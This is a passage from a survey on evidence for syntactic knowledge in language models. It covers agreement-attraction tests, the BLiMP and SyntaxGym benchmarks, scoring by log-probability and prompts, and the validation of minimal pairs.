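After the mapping, a word's nearest neighbours depended more on its function than on its meaning. Before the mapping, the nearest neighbour of *director* in one sentence was *director* in another. Afterwards it was *mother*, in a sentence about somebody's mother who was the daughter of a lawyer. The mapped vectors were also more useful than the original ELMo vectors for training a parser on a few examples. This is the best evidence here that the vectors contain structural information separable from word meaning. But Ravfogel and colleagues kept the function words, parts of speech and word positions the same within each group, so the map could preserve those properties without preserving a whole tree.

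*StructLens* (Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues, 2026) linked each token to the earlier token with the nearest vector, using the raw vectors of two causal models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, without further training. Connected groups of tokens were most likely to be contiguous in the middle layers, and shuffling the input made contiguous groups rarer. The models therefore group neighbouring words together in a way that depends on word order.

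Such groups are not parse trees, and the construction rules out many correct parses. In *The keys to the cabinet rust*, UD links *cabinet* to three earlier words, *keys*, *to* and *the*, but StructLens allows a link to only one of them. If each word is a single token, the method can recover at most three of the five links, however much syntax the vectors contain. Diego-Simón and colleagues made a more direct comparison by building trees from raw distances with no restriction on direction. Trained probes recovered the true links far more accurately than these trees did, so the parse tree is not the dominant pattern in the raw distances, and finding it takes some guidance from outside the model.

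## Subject-verb agreement as a test of structure

Agreement tests need no probe because they measure which verb form the model predicts. Whether a noun is the subject depends on its place in the tree. If a model predicts the correct verb form where rules based on word order would give the wrong one, it is therefore probably using something closer to syntactic structure. The strength of this evidence depends on which alternative rules the test sentences rule out.

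### Rules that compete with the tree

The sentence *The cabinet that the keys on the hook open rusts* contains a relative clause, *that the keys on the hook open*. The verb in the clause, *open*, agrees with its subject, *keys*, and the main verb, *rusts*, agrees with *cabinet*. The table shows the results of five simple rules on this sentence and on two versions of the earlier example. The majority rule picks whichever number, singular or plural, most of the nouns before the verb have.

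| Sentence | Verb | Latest noun | First noun | Majority of nouns | Always singular | Latest noun not in a prepositional phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The keys to the cabinet rust* | rust | wrong | right | tie | wrong | right |
| *The keys to the cabinet by the door rust* | rust | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| *The cabinet that the keys on the hook open rusts* | open | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
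| *The cabinet that the keys on the hook open rusts* | rusts | right | right | right | right | wrong |

A model has to get both verbs in the last sentence right to rule out all five. Many test sets use easier relative clauses, such as *that the keys open*, where the noun just before the verb is its subject.

Language models seem to use some of these rules at different stages of learning. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, tested causal models with 14 to 410 million parameters at many points during training. At first, the models favoured the more frequent form of each verb, *is* over *are* but *admire* over *admires*, whatever the subject was. They then began to make the verb agree with the noun just before it, so accuracy rose on simple sentences and fell on some sentences with attractors. Accuracy improved on all sentence types only after that.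 The average score hid these stages because gains on one type of sentence offset losses on another.

### Wikipedia sentences with attractors

Linzen and colleagues collected about 1.35 million cases of agreement from English Wikipedia. They trained a small LSTM on 9% of them to predict from the preceding words whether the next verb would be singular or plural. The network treated every word as an arbitrary symbol, so it could not use the plural ending *-s*. This was direct supervision, since the training data labeled each verb as singular or plural.

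The network made errors in only 0.83% of the test cases, but most of the test cases were easy. When the researchers gave the same kind of network only the common nouns, in order, its error rate was 4.2%. About 95% of the cases can therefore be solved without the verbs and function words that show how the nouns are related.

The difference was clearer in sentences with attractors. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the full network had an error rate of 6.5% with singular subjects and 5.4% with plural ones. The latest-noun rule would get every such case wrong, and the common-noun network got 46.4% wrong. With four attractors, the full network's error rate rose to 17.6%, while error rates for the networks that saw only nouns were as high as 84%.

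The full network also relied heavily on function words. In sentences with one attractor, its error rate was 3.2% without a relative clause, 9.9% with a relative clause introduced by a word like *that*, and 25% when the introductory word was omitted, as in *The landmarks this article lists here are also run-of-the-mill*.

These results are for an LSTM trained specifically on agreement. An LSTM of the same size trained only to predict the next word was wrong 6.78% of the time overall and did worse than chance on the hardest cases. Linzen and colleagues also tested a much larger Google language model, with about a billion parameters. It was wrong 28.5% of the time with one attractor, and with four it did worse than always choosing the singular. They concluded that next-word prediction alone was not enough to learn agreement.

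### Nonsense sentences and templates

Two years later, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, reran part of this test with their own LSTM language model. It did far better than Google's model and came close to the supervised network. Size cannot explain the improvement, since their model had 650 units per layer and Google's had 8,192. They attributed the improvement to careful tuning of the training settings but did not establish which settings mattered.

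In their main experiment, Gulordava and colleagues tried to remove clues from word meaning. They took sentences from UD treebanks and replaced each content word with a random one of the same grammatical form. For example, *It presents the case for marriage equality and states* became *It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds*. At least three words separated the two words that had to agree. The test covered subject-verb agreement and other kinds, such as agreement between adjectives and nouns.

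| Accuracy (%) | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, original sentences | 92.1 | 81.0 | 94.7 | 96.1 |
| LSTM, nonsense sentences | 85.5 | 74.1 | 80.8 | 88.8 |
| LSTM limited to five words, nonsense | 78.0 | 58.2 | 77.5 | 85.7 |
| Counts of five-word sequences, nonsense | 52.8 | 43.4 | 61.7 | 56.8 |

The LSTM lost between 7 and 14 points on nonsense sentences, so word meaning or familiar word combinations helped, but most of its ability did not depend on them. Italian speakers also lost about 6 points on the same test, from 94.5% to 88.4%, so a modest drop is consistent with having learned the rule. A better reason for caution is that the five-word LSTM scored only 3 points below the full model in Russian, so nearby words must have supplied much of the answer. The English results come from just 41 original sentences in two constructions. More recent collections,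 such as *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), extend agreement tests to many more languages.

Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, built plausible sentences from templates to test constructions that are rare in ordinary text. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence of a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. They also had people judge the same kinds of pairs.

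The table gives these scores alongside those of two transformers. The results for the smaller BERT come from *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities* (Goldberg, 2019), and those for GPT-2 XL, a causal model, from *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Newman, Ang and colleagues, 2021).

| Example | Verb tested | LSTM | People | BERT-base | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The author laughs* | laughs | 94 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
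| *The bankers knew the officer smiles* | smiles | 99 | 93 | 83 | 89 |
| *The farmer near the parents smiles* | smiles | 57 | 85 | 85 | 96 |
| *The officers that love the skater smile* | smile | 56 | 88 | 84 | 97 |
| *The farmer that the parents love swims* | swims | 50 | 85 | 89 | 99 |
| *The farmer that the parents love swims* | love | 84 | 78 | 95 | 98 |

The templates use every combination of singular and plural nouns, so a rule that picks the wrong noun still scores 50%. The LSTM's 99% on the second row rules out the first-noun rule, but its scores on the next three rows are close to what the latest-noun rule would give.

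In Marvin and Linzen's detailed results for sentences like *The author that the minister likes laughs*, whether the main subject was singular or plural made almost no difference to the verb form the LSTM favoured. When the noun in the relative clause was singular, the LSTM favoured the singular main verb in 83% of sentences with a singular main subject and 82% of those with a plural one. When that noun was plural, the figures were 51% and 50%. The LSTM's choice followed the noun in the clause, with an added bias towards the singular.

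### BERT and the words after the verb

Because BERT is a masked language model, Goldberg gave it the whole sentence with the verb masked and compared its scores for the two verb forms. On the Wikipedia sentences, BERT-base was right 96% to 97% of the time, whether there was one attractor or four. On the English nonsense sentences, it scored 83%, against 74% for the LSTM. Goldberg had expected a transformer to do worse than an LSTM because transformers do not process words in sequence.

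These comparisons favour BERT in one respect, since the words after the verb can reveal its number. In *The keys are tools*, the plural *tools* indicates that the verb is plural. For this reason, Goldberg left out the Wikipedia and nonsense sentences with *is* or *are*. He also had to drop verbs whose singular and plural forms were not both single tokens in BERT's vocabulary. BERT was trained on more text than the LSTMs, and Goldberg warned that the scores were not directly comparable.

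Without the later words, GPT-2 XL still scored at least 96% on all the templates with a prepositional phrase or relative clause, which is strong evidence that a model does not need them. But GPT-2 XL is much larger than the 2018 LSTM, so comparing the two does not show whether the improvement came from the architecture, the size or the training text.

The Wikipedia scores also need a better baseline than chance. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) follows Goldberg's selection of sentences with one to four attractors and reports that a lexical baseline reaches 84.7%, while always guessing the more common grammatical number gives 66.9%. BERT's 97% is still clearly higher, but much of that score can be reached without using the syntactic tree.

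*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which five versions of GPT-2 and two of RoBERTa were nearly perfect at agreement when the subject of a relative clause stood next to its verb, but fell below chance when a three-word prepositional phrase separated the two. The clause *that the keys on the hook open* has this structure, and the first four rules in the table all fail on it. The models could handle agreement across a prepositional phrase in a simple sentence but not inside another clause, so they had not learned the general rule. The same work cites Oh and Linzen's 2025 argument that current models generally surpass people on most linguistic tasks.

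### Dependence on particular verbs and nouns

Most templates use only a few verbs, which Newman and colleagues considered too few to show that a model can apply the rule to any verb. Suppose that after *The keys to the cabinet* a model correctly favours *are* over *is* but wrongly favours *exists* over *exist*. It would score 100% on a test that uses only *be* but 50% on a test that uses both verbs.

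They separated two things a researcher might want to know. One is whether the model can inflect any verb correctly. For this, they counted how often the correct form was more probable, giving every verb equal weight. The other is how often the model would produce a correct form when generating text. For this they calculated, over all the verbs in the list,

Σ P(correct form | context) / Σ [P(correct form | context) + P(wrong form | context)].

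If *are* and *exist* together have 70% of the probability in the example, this second score is 0.7.

Newman and colleagues compiled 3,562 verbs and used the 980 to 1,265 that suited each model's vocabulary. For verbs after a prepositional phrase, GPT-2 XL scored 96% with the original few verbs and 76% with the full list. On sentences like *The bankers knew the officer smiles*, a version of BERT-large fell from 89% to 67%. Scores weighted by probability were higher, at 84% and 92% respectively, so the models were much better with verbs to which they assigned high probability. Some of GPT-2's apparent errors may be legitimate, since *The officer experience* could begin *The officer experience is overwhelming*, but Newman and colleagues say that this ambiguity does not arise when a phrase separates the subject from the verb. They also used sentences from BLiMP, a larger collection of minimal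 pairs.

In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) trained BERT from scratch many times on Wikipedia to find out whether verb frequency causes such errors. They first checked whether the model had simply memorized which subjects go with which verb forms. On natural sentences, its error rate was 3.3% for subject-verb pairs that had occurred together in training and 8.8% for pairs that had not. On nonsense sentences, the rates were 15.6% and 17.6%. A system that relied on memorized pairs would get half of the new pairs wrong, so BERT had learned something more general.

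Frequency nevertheless had a large effect. On nonsense sentences, BERT's error rate was 2.2% when the correct form was at least 16 times as common in training as the wrong one, and 62.5% when the wrong form was at least 16 times as common. This is only a correlation, so Wei and colleagues removed every sentence containing any of 60 verbs from the training data and put back controlled numbers of them. The model made more errors on rarer verbs, even when their singular and plural forms were equally frequent. Making the wrong form more common also increased errors when the frequency of the correct form was held fixed.

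Probes suggested that these two effects have different causes. For rare verbs, BERT's vectors often failed to encode whether a form was singular or plural, so the model could not apply an agreement rule even if it had one. For verbs with one dominant form, the vectors did encode this, but BERT still predicted the more common form. Wei and colleagues could not tell whether its frequency had overridden the rule or whether the model had no rule for such cases.

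The most damaging result for BERT comes from nonsense versions of Marvin and Linzen's templates. In *Does BERT really agree?*, Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022) generated 10,000 sentences for each template, such as *The gift in the origins reflects*. BERT mostly did well when no attractor intervened, but its accuracy fell close to chance with a single attractor. Goldberg had found 81% accuracy on nonsense sentences with one attractor, but from only 63 sentence pairs. Those sentences also came from real text, which has a more varied structure than the short templates Lasri and colleagues used.

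They then replaced one word at a time in natural sentences that fitted the templates. Replacing the distant subject had little effect, but replacing the verb or words near it could do much more harm, even when those words belonged to another clause and had no role in the agreement rule. Lasri and colleagues did not test people on the same sentences, but BERT's drop was much larger than the 6 points that Italian speakers lost on nonsense. BERT's success with attractors therefore depended partly on familiar combinations of words.

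*(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) replaces the subject with an invented noun, *wug* or *wugs*, so that a model cannot rely on having seen that subject with that verb. It also varies the number of attractors.

### Attraction errors in people and models

People make attraction errors too, so it matters whether models make the same ones. In *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans*, Linzen and Leonard (2018) asked 384 people to complete sentence openings with *is* or *are*, and gave the same openings to LSTMs trained directly on verb number. Both people and LSTMs made more errors when the opening contained an attractor, especially when the subject was singular and the attractor plural.

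People and the networks differed on relative clauses. After a singular subject, people made somewhat fewer errors when the plural noun was in a relative clause (*The demo tape that promoted the rock singers*) than when it was in a prepositional phrase (*The demo tape from the popular rock singers*). The usual explanation is that the clause boundary shields the subject from interference. The networks made many more errors with relative clauses, with error rates of up to 30% in the smaller ones. Linzen and Leonard attributed this to the networks having learned to treat relative clauses as short. As the clause in *The lion that the extremely hungry tigers ate* grew longer, the networks increasingly tended to make *ate* agree with *lion*, even though *tigers* was right next to it.

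A second experiment used openings like *The bird that ate the worms near the trees*. For people, *worms* alone was as strong an attractor as *worms* and *trees* together, whereas in the networks the effects of the two nouns added up.

*Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) similarly compared the surprisal of the verb in eleven causal transformers with how long people took to read it. The largest model was Gemma-3 with 4 billion parameters. The wrong verb slows readers less in *The key to the cabinets were rusty* than in *The key to the cabinet were rusty*, because *cabinets* appears to match *were*. Readers show no such effect if the sentence is grammatical or the subject is plural.

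With prepositional phrases, the models mostly matched this pattern. A plural attractor lowered the surprisal of the wrong verb after a singular subject by 2.4 bits on average. The correct verb was still about 5 bits less surprising, or roughly 30 times as probable. Attraction usually weakened the models' preference for the correct verb without reversing it. Nine of the eleven models also showed an effect with plural subjects that the readers did not show.

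With relative clauses such as *The marines who the officer wants to promote*, no model reproduced the human pattern, and the models' results differed from one another. The two Gemma-3 models were the furthest from the human pattern, so greater size did not help, though these models are still small by 2026 standards.

*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that models' agreement errors differ from people's. On this view, people who know the rule still make errors because their time and memory are limited, but there is no reason to expect more time or memory to change a model's choice.

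The experiments support only part of this distinction. People in Linzen and Leonard's study still made attraction errors when they had unlimited time, though somewhat fewer. Wei and colleagues' results also suggest that a model can contain the relevant information and not use it, since BERT predicted the more common verb form even when its vectors contained the verb's number. Confirming this would require intervening on the vectors, an approach that *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) develops for more recent models.

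A model can make agreement errors similar to people's without processing grammar as people do. Von der Malsburg and Padó point out that the training text contains people's errors, so a model may have learned to imitate them. The differences between models and people on relative clauses are more informative, because imitation would not produce errors that people do not make.

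## BLiMP and tests by minimal pairs

A model could master subject-verb agreement without learning much else about English. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) built a broader test, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (*BLiMP*). Its 67,000 pairs of sentences cover 12 areas of English grammar. As in Marvin and Linzen's tests, a model passes a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. The two sentences are almost the same, so most influences on probability other than grammar should cancel out.

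### How the pairs are made

Linguists wrote BLiMP's 67 templates, and a program filled in each one 1,000 times from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items. Labels on the words, such as whether a verb can take an object, keep the program from adding unintended errors. The two sentences in each pair have the same length and differ in one word or in word order.

| Area | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Rule |
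|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | *The sisters who met Cheryl bake* | *The sisters who met Cheryl bakes* | The verb agrees with *sisters*, not with *Cheryl* |
| Binding | *Carlos said that Lori helped him* | *Carlos said that Lori helped himself* | *Himself* must refer to someone in its own clause |
| Islands | *Who has Colleen aggravated before kissing Judy?* | *Who has Colleen aggravated Judy before kissing?* | A question word can't stand for something missing from certain phrases, called islands, such as the one with *before* |
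| Polarity items | *Only Bill would ever complain* | *Even Bill would ever complain* | *Ever* needs a negative or a word like *only* |

To check the labels, Warstadt and colleagues had 20 people judge five pairs from each template. The majority agreed with the label on 96.4% of the pairs, and individual judgments matched it 88.6% of the time. A template stayed in the benchmark only if the majority agreed with the label on at least four of its five pairs, and two templates failed. The checks covered 335 of the 67,000 pairs, so the other labels depend on the templates being correct.

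### From probabilities to a score

For a causal model, the score of a sentence is its total log-probability:

LP(sentence) = Σ log p(word t | all the words before it).

Warstadt and colleagues discuss the pair *The cats are numerous* and *The cats is numerous*. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.02 to *are* and 0.04 to *is* after *The cats*, making the wrong verb more likely. It assigns *numerous* a probability of 0.001 after *are* and 0.0001 after *is*. With natural logarithms, the last two words add −3.9 − 6.9 = −10.8 to the score of the acceptable sentence and −3.2 − 9.2 = −12.4 to the score of the other. The model passes because the difference on *numerous* outweighs its mistake on the verb.

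A model can also favor the correct word but fail the test because of the words that follow it. When Warstadt and colleagues compared probabilities only at the word that decides acceptability, the averages over many templates were similar to those for whole sentences. But Transformer-XL, one of the models they tested, did much worse on binding and two kinds of agreement with whole sentences than with single words.

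For masked models like BERT, researchers use a pseudo-log-likelihood instead. They mask each word in turn and add up the results:

PLL(sentence) = Σ log p(word t | all the other words).

Suppose a masked language model scores *The cats annoy Tim* and *The cats annoys Tim*. With the verb masked, it gives *annoy* a probability of 0.01 and *annoys* 0.001. With the subject noun masked, it gives *cats* 0.02 before *annoy* and 0.002 before *annoys*. If *The* and *Tim* score the same in both sentences, the acceptable sentence's summed natural log probability is higher by 2.3 + 2.3 = 4.6. The agreement error counts twice, at the verb and at the noun. In a causal model it would count only at the verb and in the words after it, so the two kinds of score are not strictly comparable.

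### Scores in 2019 and since

The table gives the original results in percent; guessing would give 50%. The 5-gram model predicts each word from the four before it, using counts from 3.1 billion words of news. The LSTM is from Gulordava and colleagues. Transformer-XL is a causal transformer trained on about 100 million words of Wikipedia. This version of GPT-2 has 774 million parameters and was trained on roughly 8 billion words of web text.

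| Area | 5-gram | LSTM | Transformer-XL | GPT-2 | Individual people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive agreement (*themselves*, *herself*) | 47.9 | 91.7 | 94.1 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Determiner-noun agreement (*that chair*) | 70.0 | 85.4 | 83.0 | 93.3 | 92.2 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 60.3 | 80.1 | 76.0 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Irregular forms (*broke*, *broken*) | 79.5 | 89.1 | 78.2 | 84.1 | 97.0 |
| Ellipsis (leaving words out) | 36.9 | 67.6 | 77.2 | 86.6 | 85.0 |
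| Filler-gap (question words and the gaps they fill) | 60.2 | 73.9 | 66.6 | 81.3 | 86.9 |
| Control and raising (*bound to be*, *unable to be*) | 68.5 | 67.0 | 71.5 | 80.5 | 83.9 |
| Binding | 64.4 | 73.5 | 74.7 | 80.1 | 87.3 |
| Argument structure (which nouns a verb takes) | 71.9 | 73.2 | 69.5 | 78.3 | 90.0 |
| Polarity items | 45.5 | 51.7 | 55.2 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
| Quantifiers (*fewer than*, *at most*) | 53.5 | 64.5 | 69.3 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
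| Islands | 57.2 | 46.6 | 48.4 | 70.6 | 84.9 |
| All pairs | 61.2 | 69.8 | 69.6 | 81.5 | 88.6 |

GPT-2 scored close to or above people on agreement, but 14 points below them on islands. Warstadt and colleagues thought the amount of training text mattered most, because the LSTM and Transformer-XL were trained on similar amounts and had similar scores, and four sizes of GPT-2 differed little in score.

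They also retrained the two smaller models on different amounts of text and estimated that these models would need well over 10²⁰ tokens to reach human level on islands and polarity items. This estimate does not apply to other models. Transformer-XL gained about 0.4 points on islands each time its training text doubled. GPT-2's training text was larger by a little over six doublings, which at that rate would add 2.5 points, but GPT-2 scored 22 points higher than Transformer-XL.

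*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) is the broadest review of later results. It covers 337 of the 636 papers found in a systematic search for studies of syntax in transformers up to July 2025, excluding papers on other architectures and papers without experiments. For BLiMP, 25 papers had scores that could be compared, and 11 of them reported each area separately.

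The best model matched or exceeded human accuracy in 7 of the 11 categories compared. Human accuracy here, as in the table above, is that of individual people, and matching the majority of judges would be harder. The median model scored above 85% on every kind of agreement, but below 75% on binding, argument structure, polarity items, control and raising, quantifiers and islands. Graichen and colleagues place these lower-scoring categories at the border between syntax and meaning.

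The models in the review averaged 72%, lower than GPT-2's score in 2019. That average counts small models equally with the best ones, so it is a poor measure of what the best models can do. Models that did well in one area usually did well in others, with an average rank correlation of 0.58. Graichen and colleagues see this as a sign of general syntactic ability, though it could also mean that some models predict all kinds of text better.

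Masked models scored about 9 points higher than causal models trained on the same amount of text. Graichen and colleagues suggest that training on the context on both sides of a word produces better sentence representations. But the two types also need different scoring methods, and all the models trained on more than 30 billion tokens were causal.

Larger and newer causal models have not scored much higher overall. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) tested seven base models (models trained only to predict text) from the Mistral, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 4 families. Most have 7 to 72 billion parameters, and all seven scored between 78.4% and 81.9% on the original pairs, about the same as GPT-2.

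### Low scores with different causes

A model can score low even if it has learned the rule. One template for polarity items pairs *Should Monica ever grin?* with *Monica should ever grin*. People chose the question 98% of the time, GPT-2 67% and the LSTM 2%. The LSTM was trained on encyclopedia articles, which contain few questions, so it probably gave any question a low probability, whether or not it contained *ever*.

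White and Arase also put each sentence into a prompt that asks whether it is grammatically acceptable. A model passed if *yes* was more probable for the acceptable sentence than for the unacceptable one. On new pairs from the same template, base models averaged 65% by total log-probability and 96% by this method, though the 96% excludes the smallest Gemma model, which could barely do the task. Total log-probability, the usual score, therefore understated how well the models could tell the sentences apart.

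In one BLiMP template, *Martin did find out what every cashier that shouldn't drink wore* is acceptable, but replacing *what* with *that* makes it unacceptable because *wore* then has no object. The LSTM chose the acceptable sentence 14% of the time and GPT-2 56%. In a matching template where nothing is missing and *that* is the right word, they scored 97% and 94%. A preference for *that* over question words, regardless of the rest of the sentence, would produce this pattern.

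White and Arase's base models averaged 34% on the original pairs that need *what*, compared with 75% for individual people. On new pairs with common words, the models averaged 14% by log-probability and 36% by the yes-or-no method, so the choice of scoring method does not explain this failure. Averaging the results over the two templates would hide it.

The effect of attractors also depends on how the sentences are scored. On BLiMP's original pairs, an attractor in a relative clause lowered the base models' accuracy by a median of 22 points. When White and Arase put the line "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable" before each sentence, the drop shrank to 4 points.

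Total log-probability can be misleading for instruction-tuned models. On White and Arase's new pairs, the instruction-tuned version of the larger Gemma 4 model scored 59% by log-probability and 88% by the yes-or-no method. After instruction tuning, the probability of a bare sentence may reflect conversational format more than grammar. The yes-or-no method can also mislead, because a model can learn to answer questions about grammar from textbooks and other text about language without necessarily following the rules when it predicts words.

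### Templates and simple rules

Filling one template 1,000 times gives many sentences but little variety in structure. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues, 2023) showed that rules without any tree can do well on such templates. In four of the six templates for subject-verb agreement, the subject comes right before the verb. The other two include an attractor, but the subject is always the first noun. A model that makes every verb agree with the first noun would pass all six.

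They wrote a simple rule of this kind for each of the 67 templates, such as checking for a particular word at a particular position. The rules averaged 84.35%, higher than GPT-2's score, and were perfect on 14 templates.

This shows that a high score does not require syntactic structure, but it does not show that language models use such rules. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues had seen the benchmark and could choose a different rule for each template, while a model receives only the sentences. The attractor results are also evidence against the first-noun rule. GPT-2 and the LSTM lost 20 points or more when an attractor intervened, whereas a model following the first-noun rule would have lost none.

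Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also object to implausible sentences, such as BLiMP's *Sam ran around some glaciers*. Warstadt and colleagues consider them harmless because both sentences in a pair are equally implausible. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues reply that implausibility might interact with the grammatical contrast, and that earlier research found it can affect people's judgments even when they choose between two sentences.

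As an alternative, Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend sentences that linguists wrote by hand for a textbook and a research journal. The collection has eight plausible examples of each of 519 sentence types, and many people have rated how acceptable they are. All the language models they tested, including BERT and several small versions of RoBERTa, were further from human accuracy on these sentences than on BLiMP. A model that predicts each word from the previous two, with a correction for sentence length and word frequency, did about as well as BabyBERTa, a small masked model designed to learn from speech to children. The neural models' scores also varied more than people's ratings among sentences with the same structure.

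N-gram models can show which pairs are easy in this way. In *BLiMP*, the 5-gram model scored only 61.2% overall, so most of the benchmark needs more than counts of short word sequences. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of baseline on a separate set of 12,866 pairs for polarity items in 33 languages, made by altering real sentences. Multilingual models averaged 94.5% on the pairs that a 5-gram model got right and 87.7% on the rest. The gap was 13.1 points for the smallest model, which has 1 billion parameters, and 2.8 points for the 27-billion-parameter model in the same family. Larger models therefore depend less on whatever makes a pair easy for an n-gram model.

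All the multilingual models scored at least 98% on the English pairs, where the 5-gram model scored 62.3%. The median BLiMP score for polarity items, below 75%, is therefore a poor guide to how recent models handle these items in real sentences. As Güven and colleagues point out, BLiMP's pairs test only the word *ever*. They also include the questions on which scoring by log-probability works badly.

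### Rare words

BLiMP mostly uses common words, so a model might pass because it has often seen similar phrases. White and Arase refilled all 67 BLiMP templates with common, rare and very rare words. Most words in the rarest set occur about once in every 6 million to 60 million words. One pair in that set is *These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman* and the same sentence with *lolled* in place of *lugged*.

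Very rare words made the sentences much less probable but lowered the base models' accuracy by only 0.6 to 2.6 points. Familiar word combinations can't account for most of the accuracy either. In the rarest set, 86% of the word pairs that White and Arase extracted from the sentences, such as a verb and its object, did not occur in a large collection of American English.

The average loss was small, but accuracy on some phenomena changed more. With the yes-or-no method, accuracy on argument structure fell from 87% to 77%, while accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose by about 2 points. To reject *were lolled by the gasman*, a model must have learned that *loll* takes no object, which is possible only from examples of *loll*. An agreement ending, by contrast, is visible on the word itself. White and Arase suggest that using rare words also removes misleading phrases. In one of their pairs with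 common words, the attractor *sergeants* comes right before *has* or *have*, and *sergeants have* is a familiar sequence.

People have trouble with rare words too. Three native speakers judged 720 pairs, most from templates on which the models had got worse. For those templates, the annotators could not decide on 16% of the pairs with common words and 33% of those with very rare words. When they did decide, they agreed with the label 98% of the time for common words and 88% for very rare ones. On the same pairs, the models' accuracy fell by 6.7 points, or by 4.2 points counting only pairs that at least two annotators supported. Unclear pairs therefore explain some of the models' errors, but not all.

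### Language models as judges of the pairs

Human checks are slow and expensive. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested whether language models could do them instead, using the 348 BLiMP pairs with published human judgments. For 19 of these pairs, at most half of the people had chosen the sentence labelled acceptable. In one of the 19, the benchmark labels *James is pleasant to flee from* acceptable and *James is apt to flee from* unacceptable.

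Three recent models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna) judged which sentence in each pair was better. They agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of the pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose label people rejected, while a single person caught 47%. When most labels are right, a judge can easily reach high agreement without being able to find the wrong ones.

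The models also flagged some good pairs, and not at random. Tang and Qu had Gemini rate each sentence separately and flagged a pair if the acceptable sentence did not get the higher rating. They then tested ten open models on the pairs that people supported. On BLiMP, accuracy was 15.7 points lower on the flagged pairs than on the others. The flagged group had only 23 pairs, so the interval is wide, from 2.7 to 28.9 points. On a larger set in Quebec French, the gap was 19.1 points.

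Deleting the flagged pairs would therefore remove many that are clear to people but hard for models. Over both datasets, deleting them raised the open models' accuracy 5.6 points more than deleting the same number of pairs at random. The models' ranking barely changed, so the bias mainly affects claims about how close models are to people. On BLiMP alone, filtering by Gemini and filtering by people gave the same average accuracy.

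### SyntaxGym and predictions at particular words

*A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (Hu, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) compared predictions at particular words instead of whole sentences. It used 34 sets of tests, each with about 20 to 30 items, and most items consist of four related sentences. The tests are available on an online platform called SyntaxGym, to which *Assessing the Syntactic Capabilities of Transformer-based Multilingual Language Models* (2021) added a Spanish version.

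One test uses the sentence *The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home*. Readers first take *kicked* as the main verb, then stumble at *found*, which shows that the child was kicked. Replacing *kicked* with *forgotten* makes the sentence easier because *forgotten* cannot be the main verb. Adding *who was* before *kicked* also helps because it marks the start of a relative clause. The table gives invented values for the surprisal of *found*, in bits.

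| | Sentence opening | Surprisal of *found* |
|---|---|---|
| A | *The child kicked in the chaos* | 12 |
| B | *The child forgotten in the chaos* | 9 |
| C | *The child who was kicked in the chaos* | 8 |
| D | *The child who was forgotten in the chaos* | 7 |

To pass, a model must meet three conditions. *Found* must be less surprising in B than in A, and less surprising in C than in A. The difference between C and D must also be smaller than the difference between A and B, because *forgotten* should help less once *who was* has made the structure clear. Here the model passes, with a difference of 1 bit between C and D and 3 bits between A and B. It would fail if *forgotten* made *found* more likely by the same amount with or without *who was*.

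Guessing scores about 25% on average under the stricter design, rather than 50%. *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models* (2020) notes that this design also blocks some shortcuts, such as a general preference for plural verbs. A model with that preference gets half of BLiMP's agreement pairs right if singular and plural subjects are equally common, but none if each item requires the correct verb after both a singular and a plural subject. If each item instead required correct answers with both *that* and *what*, the LSTM that scored 97% with *that* and 14% with *what* could pass at most 14% of the items.

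Hu and colleagues trained several kinds of network on 1 to 42 million words of news. The type of network affected scores on the syntactic tests more than the amount of text did. One model that also learned from parse trees matched a model trained without them on about 100 times as much text. Models that predicted ordinary text better did not reliably score higher on the tests. Warstadt and colleagues had considered training text the main factor, but they compared already trained models whose training text differed far more in size, up to about 8 billion words.

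Researchers have used SyntaxGym much less than BLiMP. Graichen and colleagues counted 3 papers that used SyntaxGym and 29 that used BLiMP. Researchers still use SyntaxGym to test models that build a parse tree as they predict words, as in *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026).

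## Probability, acceptability and grammaticality

In minimal-pair tests, a higher probability counts as a sign of better grammar. But probability and grammaticality are different properties, and some linguists doubt that anything in a language model corresponds to grammaticality.

### Three properties of a sentence

In 1957, Noam Chomsky pointed out that *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously* is grammatical, although it was then extremely improbable. The same words in reverse, *Furiously sleep ideas green colorless*, are also improbable but not grammatical.

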